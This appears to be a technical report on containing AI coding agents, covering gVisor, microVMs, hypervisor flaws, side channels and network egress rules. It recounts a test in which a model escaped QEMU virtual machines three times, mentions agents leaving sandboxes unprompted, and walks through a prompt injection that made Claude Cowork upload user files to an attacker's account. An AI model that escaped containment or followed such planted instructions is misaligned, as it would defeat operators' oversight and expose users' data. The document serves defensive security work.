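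Better evidence of active searching comes from gVisor's developers, who continuously run a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs to make it fail, and publish the results. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign that the fuzzer had discovered any of the three recent CVEs. This is weak evidence against the fuzzer, because the developers may have fixed bugs it found without requesting CVEs. Anyone assessing gVisor can at least see that the search is going on, which is not true of every sandbox with a short list of CVEs.

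### Speed and compatibility

gVisor barely slows code that only computes, because that code runs directly on the processor. It slows system calls more, because each one requires a switch from the program to the Sentry and sometimes another to the host. Google recommends microVMs (small virtual machines) over gVisor for workloads that make very many quick system calls, such as large numbers of small reads and writes. Installing packages and compiling code often make many such calls, so gVisor will slow some parts of a coding agent's job more than others.

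Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced the calls to the host made while running a Python script that loads two data-analysis libraries 100 times. gVisor's sandbox process made about 1.3 million, and the microVM system Firecracker made about 17,000. A microVM's own kernel handles most calls without involving the host, while the Sentry leaves more of the work to the host to save memory. The totals do not measure security, since a million routine reads may be safer than one call to a faulty function.

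The delays may not matter for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to setting up a network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model's response, and that sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer. These figures are rough at best, because Maiti gives no measurement method and elsewhere describes gVisor as part of a planned migration, after three generations of virtual machines without it.

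Google says gVisor starts in under 200 milliseconds, while Google's microVMs take one to two seconds and each use a fixed quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory. But in Wang and Zheng's figures, Firecracker starts faster than gVisor. Google's microVMs use different software from Firecracker and run inside another virtual machine, so operators who care about start-up time need to measure it on their own setup.

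The Sentry also has to reproduce Linux's behaviour closely enough for existing programs to work. Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested this on a large scale before running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. In an April 2026 post on the gVisor blog, they report running 74,379 programming tasks both in ordinary containers and in gVisor:

| Tasks | Passed in ordinary containers | Passed in gVisor at first | Passed in gVisor after fixes |
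|---|---|---|---|
| All 74,379 | 86.8% | 85.2% | 86.9% |
| SWE-smith (38,513) | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Multi-SWE-RL (7,046) | 27.7% | 20.5% | 26.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (89) | 100% | 94.4% | 97.8% |

About a quarter of the Multi-SWE-RL tasks that should have passed initially failed, a higher rate than the overall average suggests. The failures clustered in a few software projects, so one fix could repair hundreds of tasks. Some came from missing system calls or system files. Others came from existing race conditions in build tools, which occurred more often when system calls took longer. A bug in gVisor also made the terminal program tmux use almost a whole processor core while idle.

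After the fixes, gVisor scored about 0.1 percentage points higher than ordinary containers, which is effectively a tie. The engineers used the same tasks to find the faults and to measure the improvement, so an operator running different software will probably see results between those in the last two columns. Even so, most programs now seem to run in gVisor without changes.

### Is gVisor safer than a virtual machine?

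gVisor's *Security Model* says that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it, so it doesn't rank virtual machines against gVisor. The code that imitates hardware devices for a virtual machine can be more complex than a system call, and the program that runs the machine often has no sandbox of its own. gVisor imitates no devices, and it can use the same processor features as a virtual machine. The project therefore argues that the presence of virtualization hardware doesn't show that a system is safer.

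gVisor's own introduction for researchers describes virtual machines as the "gold standard" of workload isolation, with overhead as their main drawback. The processor enforces the boundary around a virtual machine, even against a program that has taken over the guest kernel. Some of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements also favour microVMs. Firecracker's filter permitted 55 host calls, compared with gVisor's 84. In 28 checks for information about the host, the Firecracker product revealed nothing, gVisor revealed the machine's total memory and product name, and an ordinary container revealed ten such details. Andronchik and Lokhmakov caution against reading much into the two details gVisor revealed, which come from two system files that gVisor's developers haven't finished imitating.

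The recent record of flaws favours gVisor. In the same 24 months, Firecracker had two CVEs that could contribute to an escape, and Cloud Hypervisor, another program for running microVMs, had one. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, escaped three times from an older, more complex type of virtual machine. There appears to be no such published result for gVisor, perhaps because it is harder to escape from, or because nobody has given a comparable model the same task and published the outcome.

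These comparisons are too few and too uneven to show that either approach is safer in general. Many operators will choose based on their workload, because gVisor supports some graphics processors that Google's microVMs don't, while microVMs offer a full Linux kernel. An operator can also use both, because Systrap works inside a virtual machine. An agent there would have to get past the Sentry and the guest's Linux kernel before it could attack the hypervisor.

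## MicroVMs and the hypervisor boundary

Like gVisor, a virtual machine gives the agent's code its own kernel. This guest kernel is usually a complete Linux kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains that containers share the host kernel's network code, file caches and memory allocators, while each virtual machine has its own copies of these and needs only simple services from the host, such as reading a block from a disk.

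### What the processor separates

A processor with virtualization support has a guest mode, in which the guest kernel runs directly on the processor at close to full speed. Some operations make the processor stop the guest and hand control to the hypervisor.

Memory needs a different method, because stopping the guest at every access would be far too slow. The processor instead translates each address twice. The guest kernel's table g turns a program's address v into an address that the guest treats as physical memory. The hypervisor's table h then turns that address into a real location on the host:

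*location = h(g(v))*

The guest kernel can put any entries in g but cannot change h. If every entry in h points to memory that the hypervisor has assigned to this guest, then h(g(v)) is in that memory for every possible g and v. An agent that takes over the guest kernel therefore cannot reach the host's own memory by rewriting g. This guarantee depends on the processor applying both tables correctly and on the hypervisor making no mistakes in h.

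*Dirty Frag*, a forum post, describes a Linux kernel flaw of the same name that let a program corrupt the kernel's in-memory copies of files. In a microVM, those copies belonged to the guest kernel, so the damage stayed inside the VM, even though the code there started with more privileges than the code in a container used for comparison.

### What happens when a guest uses a device

Suppose the agent's test suite, now in a virtual machine, reads notes.txt. If the guest kernel already has the file in memory, it answers without involving the host. Otherwise it has to read the virtual disk:

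1. The guest's disk driver writes a request into guest memory, with the number of the block it needs, and signals the disk.
2. The signal makes the processor stop the guest and run KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that manages virtualization hardware.
3. KVM passes the signal to the machine monitor, an ordinary host program that creates the virtual machine and imitates its devices.
4. The machine monitor reads the request, checks it, and makes a system call to read the block from a file on the host.
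5. It copies the block into guest memory and notifies the guest kernel, which gives the data to the test suite.

KVM, the machine monitor, and the host kernel code behind the machine monitor's system call have now all handled input from the guest, and all three belong to the trusted computing base. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can put anything in the request, and can change it while the machine monitor is reading it, because the request is in the guest's memory. The machine monitor therefore has to copy the request before checking it, for the same reason that a seccomp supervisor has to copy a file name.

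Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, compared KVM with the machine monitor QEMU. Most of the flaws that researchers had disclosed, and every publicly available exploit, affected QEMU and its device support. KVM exposes much less code, but a flaw there is more valuable to an attacker because KVM is part of the host kernel, and anyone who can run code there controls the machine. An operator can put a machine monitor in its own sandbox, which an attacker who takes over the monitor must still escape.

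### QEMU and Firecracker

QEMU is a virtual machine monitor that can imitate many kinds of computer, with displays, USB ports, sound cards and decades-old disk controllers, so almost any operating system will run on it. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, is designed to start a Linux guest quickly and expose little of the host.

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | A very wide range, including old hardware | A handful, mainly a network card, a disk and a text console |
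| Language | C | Rust |
| Approximate size | 1.4 million lines | 50,000 lines |

The sizes come from My Weird Prompts' *The Sandboxing Tradeoff in Agent Design*. By these figures, QEMU is 28 times as large, but this overstates the difference for any one virtual machine, because much of QEMU's code supports processors and devices that the machine never uses. The language also matters, because Rust prevents most of the memory errors that have caused trouble in QEMU, although Wilhelm notes that other kinds of flaw remain possible.

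A launcher called the jailer confines Firecracker before any guest code runs. It restricts the Firecracker process to one folder, places it in separate namespaces and takes away its administrator rights. A seccomp filter then limits its system calls. An attacker who takes over Firecracker through a faulty device still has to escape from a restricted process, much like an attacker who takes over gVisor's Sentry. Operators can confine QEMU with similar tools, but they or their management software must set this up.

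MicroVMs also start quickly and add little memory overhead. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that a Firecracker microVM could start in about 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 MB of memory on top of the guest's own. My Weird Prompts gives similar figures, of 125 to 180 milliseconds and 3 to 5 MB. At 5 MB each, 1,000 microVMs add about 5 GB to a server's memory use. This overhead is low enough for an operator to give every agent session its own microVM and delete it afterwards, although the guests' own kernels and programs need far more memory.

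Kata Containers brings the same separation to existing container tools by running each container, or group of containers, in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic built the local version of Cowork on the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows. Cowork enforces two of its six main controls outside the guest kernel and four inside. The outer boundary consists of the hypervisor and vsock, a direct channel between guest and host. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists network filtering, system call restrictions and separate users for each session among the inner controls. Anthropic says it deliberately kept the inner four minimal because the outer layers provide the rest of the protection.

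The difference becomes important if the agent gains administrator rights in the guest, which on Linux means becoming the root user:

| Control | Where it operates | Its value once the agent is root in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of guest and host memory | Outside the guest | It still holds |
| Vsock channel | Outside the guest | The agent can send any message, so safety depends on how the host program handles it |
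| Network filter | Inside the guest | The agent can change it or switch it off |
| System call restrictions | Inside the guest | The agent can start processes without them |
| Separate user for each session | Inside the guest | Root can read every session's files |

The controls inside the guest can still stop a mistaken command or a simple injected instruction, and an agent has to find a flaw in the guest before it can remove those controls.

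Anthropic also offers three ways to share a folder with the guest: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third protects against an agent deleting files by mistake, but the agent can still replace their contents. Anthropic warns developers to resolve links before checking a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it.

In July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI found that Cowork's file sharing relied too heavily on the guest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the macOS version shared the host's whole file system with the guest and relied on the guest's Linux kernel to let only root access it. The researchers became root through a flaw in that kernel. The agent could then read and write any file that the logged-in Mac user could, including saved keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish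 AI estimated that about 500,000 users had been exposed.

The hypervisor provided exactly the file share that Cowork had configured, so it had not failed. But the rule that the agent could use only the chosen folder turned out to be enforced inside the guest. Anthropic had written two months earlier that nothing else on the host was visible from the guest, which was true only as long as the guest's kernel enforced that rule. If the host had shared only the chosen folder, the rule would have held whatever happened inside the guest.

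According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Later versions of Cowork, however, run in the cloud by default. In a cloud session, the agent loop and its code run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. All traffic leaving the sandbox goes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure, so the network filter has moved from inside the sandbox to outside it. Code that escaped the sandbox would also reach a server instead of the user's laptop, which protects the user's files but makes the separation between customers more important.

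Existing desktop deployments still use local virtual machines. They are also standard in Claude for Government, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*. There the virtual machine runs Cowork's shell commands and code, while the agent loop, the built-in file tools and the connections to other services run on the user's device, outside the hypervisor's protection. If the virtual machine fails to start, Cowork's shell commands return an error, which is safer than Claude Code's default of running commands unprotected when its sandbox is unavailable.

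Docker takes a simpler approach in its microVM sandboxes for coding agents. The agent can act as root inside the microVM, and Docker states that the hypervisor provides the isolation, not privilege separation within the guest. This leaves no controls inside the guest for an operator to overestimate. Everything the host shares with the microVM, usually the project folder and a store of agent skills, has to be safe to expose to an agent with root access.

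### An agent told to escape

SandboxEscapeBench left out escapes through a hypervisor. The best-known public test of such an escape comes from the security firm Trail of Bits, where Artem Dinaburg had early access to OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber in August 2026. He asked the model to break out of an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a Linux desktop and read a particular file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine, and its longest stretch of work largely without help lasted about 12 hours.

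Dinaburg counted three escapes, and strengthened the host after each of the first two:

- At first the host's kernel lacked the fix for a flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. The agent wrote an attack on it.
- Dinaburg then installed every update that the Linux distribution offered. The agent got out through flaws that the software's developers had already fixed but whose fixes had not reached the distribution.
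- Dinaburg then built QEMU from its latest source code, with only the necessary features. The agent found several flaws that nobody had reported and got out again.

The first result is weaker than the other two because the attack crashed the host without reading the file. Dinaburg still counted it because he judged that more revision would have made the attack work. The third result is the most informative because it shows that removing unneeded features from QEMU and updating it did not protect the host.

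The host's setup made the agent's job easier. It ran Debian 12, an older release that receives some fixes late, which explains much of the first two results but little of the third. Dinaburg had also switched off the kernel's protections against hardware flaws, as some users do for speed. The agent tried to exploit this to read the host's memory, but the method was too unreliable, so the reported escapes do not seem to have depended on it.

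The agent's starting point may have mattered more. Dinaburg launched it on the host and gave it a login to the virtual machine, so that it would survive when the virtual machine crashed. An agent on the host can find out exactly which software it has to defeat. An agent confined to the guest would have to guess or test, and would lose its place if the virtual machine crashed. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the host after crashes, and a company's operators would probably have noticed and investigated those crashes.

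Finally, Dinaburg had told the agent that escaping was the way to win a hacking contest, so the test, like SandboxEscapeBench, measured the agent's ability to escape, not its inclination to. But the month before, OpenAI's agents had left their sandboxes on a large scale without being told to.

### What is known about minimal machines

Trail of Bits also tried Firecracker. tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs* reports that it was the only environment the agent failed to escape. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes Firecracker as providing some containment, but with vulnerabilities remaining. One agent's failure is modest evidence that Firecracker is harder to escape than QEMU, which the same agent did escape, and it gives little idea of how much harder.

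Less than three months later, researchers did escape from Firecracker. The flaw, called PwnEscape, first became known through a contest run by Vercel, a hosting company that runs customers' code, including code from AI agents, in Firecracker sandboxes. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive confirmed the discovery on 3 October and said the flaw was in KVM. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) instead places it in the host kernel's network code, which mishandled checksums on packets from guests. The researcher who found it, Paulos Yibelo, could read some of the host's memory from Vercel's production sandboxes, but took full control of a host only in a private laboratory.

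*Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported on 19 October that Linux developers had released a fix. In November, researchers used the same flaw to demonstrate a complete breakout from Firecracker, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, reported that they gained root on the host.

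PwnEscape corrects the usual assessment of microVMs, which leaves out the host kernel code behind the machine monitor's system calls. *Dirty Frag*, for example, argues that escaping from Firecracker requires a flaw either in its 50,000 lines of Rust or in KVM. But when a guest sends a network packet, Firecracker passes it to the host's network code, the same large body of C that handles QEMU's packets, so using a smaller machine monitor does not reduce this code. An operator can avoid some of it by giving the virtual machine no network card and providing the few services it needs over vsock.

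Flaws published in 2026 have affected every layer of the arrangement. The table also draws on two vulnerability database entries, Vulners' *CVE-2026-5747* and GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210*, and on a report of the Zapscape flaw by The Hacker News (2026).

| Flaw | Component | Class | Worst reported effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker's virtual devices | Writing outside a memory area | Possibly running code on the host | Releases after 1.14.3 and 1.15.0 |
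| CVE-2026-44210 | Kata Containers | Mishandled command arguments | Reading or writing any host file | Version 3.31.0 |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | KVM on x86 processors | Faulty memory tables for nested guests | Running code on the host as root | Linux kernel update |
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | Host kernel's network code | Mishandled packet checksums | Running code on the host as root | Linux kernel update, October 2026 |

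Rust did not prevent the memory error in Firecracker. An attacker needs root in the guest to exploit it, which is no obstacle if the agent starts with root. But a successful attacker would still be under the jailer's restrictions, which are designed to contain such an attacker.

Zapscape was a mistake in the hypervisor's half of the address translation. It affects only hosts that let untrusted guests run their own virtual machines, which is called nested virtualization. Few coding agents need this feature, and an operator who turns it off removes the risk from this flaw and any similar undiscovered ones.

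Firecracker still has few published vulnerabilities, partly because it contains so little code. *Dirty Frag* also mentions that Google offers $250,000 for an escape through KVM and that only one had been publicly demonstrated. When finding such a flaw took a specialist months, the bounty and the single demonstration were reasonable evidence that escapes were difficult. They are less reassuring now that researchers have disclosed several host flaws within a few months and models can search the same source code.

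### Side channels in the hardware

A hypervisor can refuse only operations that reach it, and hardware side channels don't require any. Virtual machines on the same processor may share its caches, which hold recently used data, and its branch predictor, which predicts what a program will do next. One machine's activity changes how quickly the other's memory accesses finish. Code in one machine can therefore infer something about data in the other by timing its own accesses.

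In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of flaw that makes these channels much more serious. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts running them before the prediction is confirmed. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. The discarded work can include reading memory that the program should not be able to read, and it leaves traces in the cache that the program can then measure.

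No software layer receives an event for that discarded read. A program that leaks data this way can make the same system calls and device requests as one that only computes, so by the identical-events argument, no rule about those events can distinguish the two programs. This limit applies equally to seccomp, Landlock, gVisor and the hypervisor. The two-table guarantee doesn't cover the leak either, because it concerns only the memory a guest can address, not what the guest can infer from timing.

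Cloud machines are still exposed to new flaws of this class. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, which affected AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. The processor did not fully separate a guest's branch predictions from those of the machine monitor, so a guest could slowly read QEMU's memory. Linux developers changed the kernel to clear the branch predictor before the machine monitor runs. The slowdown is small for a guest that mostly computes but larger for one that often uses emulated devices, because each use may run the machine monitor and force the processor to relearn its predictions.

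Operators have other ways to reduce the risk, and each wastes some capacity:

- They can stop two customers from using the same processor core at the same time, or turn off the feature that lets a core run two programs at once.
- They can reserve a whole machine for one customer, which closes channels between customers but not between a guest and its own host.
- They can keep valuable secrets off the machine, so that a leak reveals little. This costs no processor time but may mean moving services elsewhere.

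The Trail of Bits agent gave up on hardware flaws even with the kernel's protections off, and had more success with software flaws. So side channels are probably not the easiest way for today's agents to escape a virtual machine. They are a bigger concern for operators who run many customers' agents on shared processors, because an attacker may want only another customer's key and can collect it slowly without leaving the virtual machine.

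### Is an ordinary virtual machine still enough?

Dinaburg concluded that operators can no longer assume that a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The main reason Dinaburg gives is that a general virtual machine exposes too much code to attack, and even a display adds more. The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed this conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), where he introduces Dinaburg's findings by saying that the method "won't work".

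Anthropic had taken a more favourable view in May 2026. It reported that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor in its products had been dependable, and that the failures had come from software it had written around them. It advised other developers to choose components that have survived years of attack over anything they build themselves.

These conclusions rest on different evidence. Anthropic described products in ordinary use, where most agents are trying to finish a task and few spend hours searching for a hypervisor flaw. The absence of known escapes is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. In 1972, Anderson made the same point about failed break-ins. Dinaburg had a model with unusual hacking skill attack one desktop computer until it succeeded. The hypervisors also differed, since Cowork uses Apple's and Microsoft's.

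Later events support both. In the Cowork incident, the hypervisor worked but Anthropic's file sharing failed, as one would expect from the company's advice. In PwnEscape, the fault was in standard Linux code that millions of machines depend on.

A virtual machine still seems sufficient against an agent that makes mistakes or follows a crude injected instruction, if the operator shares only what the agent needs. It does not seem sufficient on its own against an agent with strong hacking skills and a reason to escape, and such agents are becoming more common. tl;dr sec rates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released soon after the test, as more than an incremental improvement on its 5.6 generation.

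SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* summarises Dinaburg's practical advice as using specialised systems such as Firecracker, restricting access to the virtual machine and installing fixes quickly. tl;dr sec quotes Dinaburg as writing that "a distribution with rapid updates is now a requirement". Speed matters because an agent can study a published fix within hours. Stable distributions have traditionally held back changes to avoid breaking things, so operators who follow this advice will have to accept more breakage.

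### SideKernel and the developers without a sandbox

Many developers run AI coding agents without a sandbox, so the choice between QEMU and Firecracker does not affect them. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Among those users, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never done so. Of those without a sandbox, 60% said they had never considered using one, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

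Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and presents the results as an informal signal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so developers in general may well use sandboxes less than this group does. The sample is too small and unrepresentative to give a reliable figure.

The 33 people with experience of sandboxes complained mostly about everyday inconvenience. Eight had trouble with network connections and ports, eight disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. These problems follow from the isolation itself. A virtual machine has its own file system, so it has none of the developer's settings. It also has its own network, so a browser outside can't reach a test website running inside it.

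Prasakis built SideKernel to remove these obstacles on Macs. One command starts a microVM with the current folder already shared, and Claude Code inside it has the developer's usual skills and plugins. A proxy on the host adds the Claude login to outgoing requests, so after the first login the credentials stay outside the guest. If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available to the browser. The developer can also save installed packages for later sessions.

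Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products in 23 tests, each of which checked whether a product had a particular convenience feature. SideKernel and Docker's sandboxes each passed 19, and SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. Prasakis derived the tests from the survey but also wrote SideKernel. None of the tests measured how well the products contain an agent.

Some of the conveniences weaken the isolation. Automatic port sharing lets a malicious agent offer a service to programs on the host. Saved packages may include something a deceived agent installed, which would then be present in every later session. SideKernel can block all network traffic except the connection to Claude, but it cannot allow only a few other destinations, so a developer whose tests need a package server has to allow access to the whole internet.

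Prasakis openly accepts these risks, and for most people in the survey the realistic alternative is an agent with full access to their computer. Even when a developer uses SideKernel as intended, the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the current project folder, which Prasakis lists among the accepted risks.

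## Network rules and what an allowed destination permits

An agent in a sound virtual machine can still leak everything it can read if it has an open internet connection. It can follow a planted instruction to upload a private file without exploiting any flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains how the hosting company Vercel restricts its sandboxes' connections, and argues that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences".

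Egress controls differ mainly in how much of a connection they can read. Suppose the agent's test suite downloads a missing library from a package server. The download has four steps:

| Step | What leaves the sandbox | Control that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The server's name, sent to a resolver that returns a numeric address | Filter on name lookups |
| Connection | The address and a port number | Address and port rules |
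| Start of encryption | The server's name again, usually unencrypted | Proxy that checks the destination name |
| Request | The method, path, credentials and contents, all encrypted | Proxy that decrypts traffic |

The encryption follows a standard called TLS. In a short exchange called the handshake, the test suite and the server set up keys that nobody between them has. Since the firewall is between them, it can't read the request any more than an eavesdropper can. The firewall can usually read the server's name, because one machine may host many sites and needs the name to choose the right certificate before encryption can begin.

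If a control does not decrypt traffic, the only differences it can detect between a download from the package server and an upload to it are timing and size. A rule about destinations has to allow both or refuse both, because the destination is the same.

### No network at all

If the sandbox has no network connection, no program inside can send data over the network, whatever it has read. This guarantee holds only if the kernel or hypervisor correctly withholds the connection and name lookup is blocked too. A program can put data in the name it looks up, and an ordinary resolver forwards that name to whoever runs the domain.

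AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers an isolated mode for code that agents run in its AgentCore service. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reported in April that this mode left name lookup open, so data could still get out. Unit 42, the research group that published the finding, had told AWS beforehand, and AWS made internal changes. Vercel says its strictest mode also blocks name lookups.

GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. The package did not properly enforce network limits when the operator listed no allowed domains. Operators who list no domains probably want to block all network access, so the bug affected those who wanted the strictest limits. Version 0.0.16 fixed it.

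Cutting off the network stops an agent from installing packages, fetching code or querying a database. Operators can limit this disruption by changing the network rules during a session. Vercel suggests opening the network to install packages, closing it before untrusted code runs, and reopening it to deliver results once the user approves. The order matters for secrets because package installers often run code from the packages they install, and that code can send out any key already in the sandbox while the network is open. When the network reopens, anything the untrusted code read can be sent out with the results.

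The rule also covers only the sandbox. When the tests finish, the agent loop sends their output to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Anthropic notes that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

### Address and port rules

An operator who needs some connectivity can give the kernel or a firewall a list of permitted addresses and ports. These rules add little overhead, apply to every protocol and need no decryption. They suit machines whose addresses the operator controls. For example, a firewall can let the tests reach one database on a company's private network and block the rest of that network, which stops a deceived agent from probing other internal services.

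Address and port rules suit the public internet less well. Large services change their addresses, so a list that works today may block the package server tomorrow. Hosting companies also serve many unrelated sites from one address. If the package server shares its address with a site that an attacker has rented, connections to both use the same address and port, so a rule can't allow one without the other. Wang and Zheng, who built the Sandlock sandbox, call these rules "necessary but not sufficient" for this reason.

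The rule guarantees that packets go only to certain machines, so the operator has to trust everyone who can put a site on those machines.

### Name lookup

A DNS resolver that answers only for listed names stops ordinary programs from finding any other server. It guarantees little by itself, because a program that already has an address doesn't need the resolver. It is useful together with rules on connections, and it closes the gap left by AgentCore's isolated mode.

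A rule based on names also depends on whoever controls each name, since they can point it at a new address at any time, including one inside the operator's own network. Sandlock avoids this by looking up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and using that address for the rest of the run. As a result, operators can't write a rule for "any name ending in example.com", and a long session may lose its connection if the service moves to a new address. The fixed address may still be shared.

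### Checking the destination name

A proxy that reads the name in the TLS handshake can distinguish between two sites at the same address. Vercel's firewall works this way. It runs on the host, outside the microVM, and the host redirects every outgoing TCP connection and name lookup to it. The firewall checks the name at the start of the handshake against a list of domains and the address against a list of addresses. If both pass, it connects to the server and forwards the encrypted data unchanged. If a storage service gives each customer's storage area its own name, an operator can allow one area and refuse the others.

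Claude Code's sandbox reaches a similar result without redirecting traffic. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. A program that can't use a proxy therefore has no network access.

These proxies can guarantee that a connection opens only if it names a permitted domain. But the program in the sandbox supplies that name, so the proxy must also ensure that the connection leads to a server for that domain. Tuttle's list of recent kinds of failure includes hostnames that a policy engine and a proxy interpreted differently. The encrypted request sent after the handshake can also name a different site from the one in the handshake, and the hosting company then decides whether its server accepts the mismatch.

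Some connections have no readable hostname, because many older protocols never send one and a newer TLS extension encrypts it. The proxy has to refuse these connections or filter them by address alone, so an operator who refuses them will break some legitimate software.

### Decrypting the request

To apply a rule such as "download packages but never upload anything", the proxy has to read the request. The operator creates a certificate authority, which is a key for signing certificates, and configures the sandboxed programs to trust it. When the tests connect to the package server, the proxy presents a certificate for that server's name, signed with this key. The proxy then decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

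The proxy can then check the request's method, path, credentials and contents. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code has a proxy that inspects each Git operation, for example to ensure the agent pushes only to the branch the user configured. A proxy that checks only the destination name could not enforce that rule, because pushes to every branch go to the same server. Vercel also lets operators forward requests to their own proxy, which can remove sensitive fields or scan packages before they reach the sandbox.

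This adds much to the trusted computing base. The proxy handles passwords and private data in readable form, and it must interpret each request exactly as the server will. Anyone who stole the signing key could also impersonate any website to the sandbox. Vercel limits the risk by creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, discarding it when the sandbox stops, and decrypting only traffic to domains whose rules require it. Sandlock leaves decryption off unless the operator turns it on.

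Decryption also breaks programs that accept only certificates from a built-in list. Even a proxy that reads all traffic cannot close covert channels, because the choice and timing of permitted requests can still carry information.

### How files left Claude Cowork through a permitted service

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which then ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days later the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Willison (2026) drew attention to it on 14 January in a post with the same title, and Anthropic later gave its own account.

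Cowork's network rules allowed only listed domains. The list included api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models, because Cowork could not work without it. Anthropic also provides file storage to all its customers through this address.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key (a password for programs) for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the storage service with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

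The theft broke none of the rules. Claude read only files in the folder the user had chosen, it contacted only a permitted domain, and nothing escaped from the virtual machine. The only important difference between the theft and a legitimate upload was the key attached to the request, which the proxy did not check.

Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported within days that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. It accepts only requests with the token Anthropic issued to the current session, so it rejects a key that arrives in a file. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

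With this rule, a deceived agent can still upload the user's files, but only to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read them, so the rule doesn't have to distinguish good uploads from bad ones.

Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. A proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could also identify where a request came from, so this reason does not explain why the proxy had to be inside the guest. An agent that became root in the guest could switch off a proxy there but not one outside it, and researchers did become root in Cowork's guest that July.

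### An allowed domain grants its functions

Anthropic now describes its list of allowed domains as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing a domain allows every function reachable through it. It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. In Cowork, permission to query a model also gave permission to store files in any customer's account.

Most useful destinations accept data as well as send it. A site that hosts code also accepts comments and new projects, and a chat service that delivers alerts also accepts messages. If an operator allows ten domains and each offers 50 kinds of request, the list permits 500 kinds of request, and one that stores data where a stranger can read it is enough for a leak. That count excludes flaws in the permitted services. GitLab (2026) recounts that agents reached the internet through a flaw in a permitted package proxy before the Hugging Face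 break-in.

Before allowing a domain, an operator can ask who else has an account there. If only the operator's own company can read what the service stores, an upload exposes much less. If anyone can register, checking only the domain name gives almost no protection against a determined thief, and the operator needs a proxy that checks the path or the account.

Anthropic cites this proxy as a case where its own software failed while the standard isolation tools held. This slightly overstates the code's fault, because the code enforced the rule Anthropic had given it. The mistake was in the rule, and a longer-established proxy with the same rule would have allowed the same upload.

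Operators can't fully follow Anthropic's advice to prefer well-tested components, because established isolation tools don't interpret web requests. Somebody has to write a layer that does and decide what each service may do. The bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime was also in its network limits.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In August 2026 Vercel offered up to $1 million in rewards for breaking its sandbox. It counted defeating the firewall as breaking the security boundary, even if the attacker never left the microVM. Few companies define their boundary so broadly, but the definition makes sense for customers whose main worry is stolen data.

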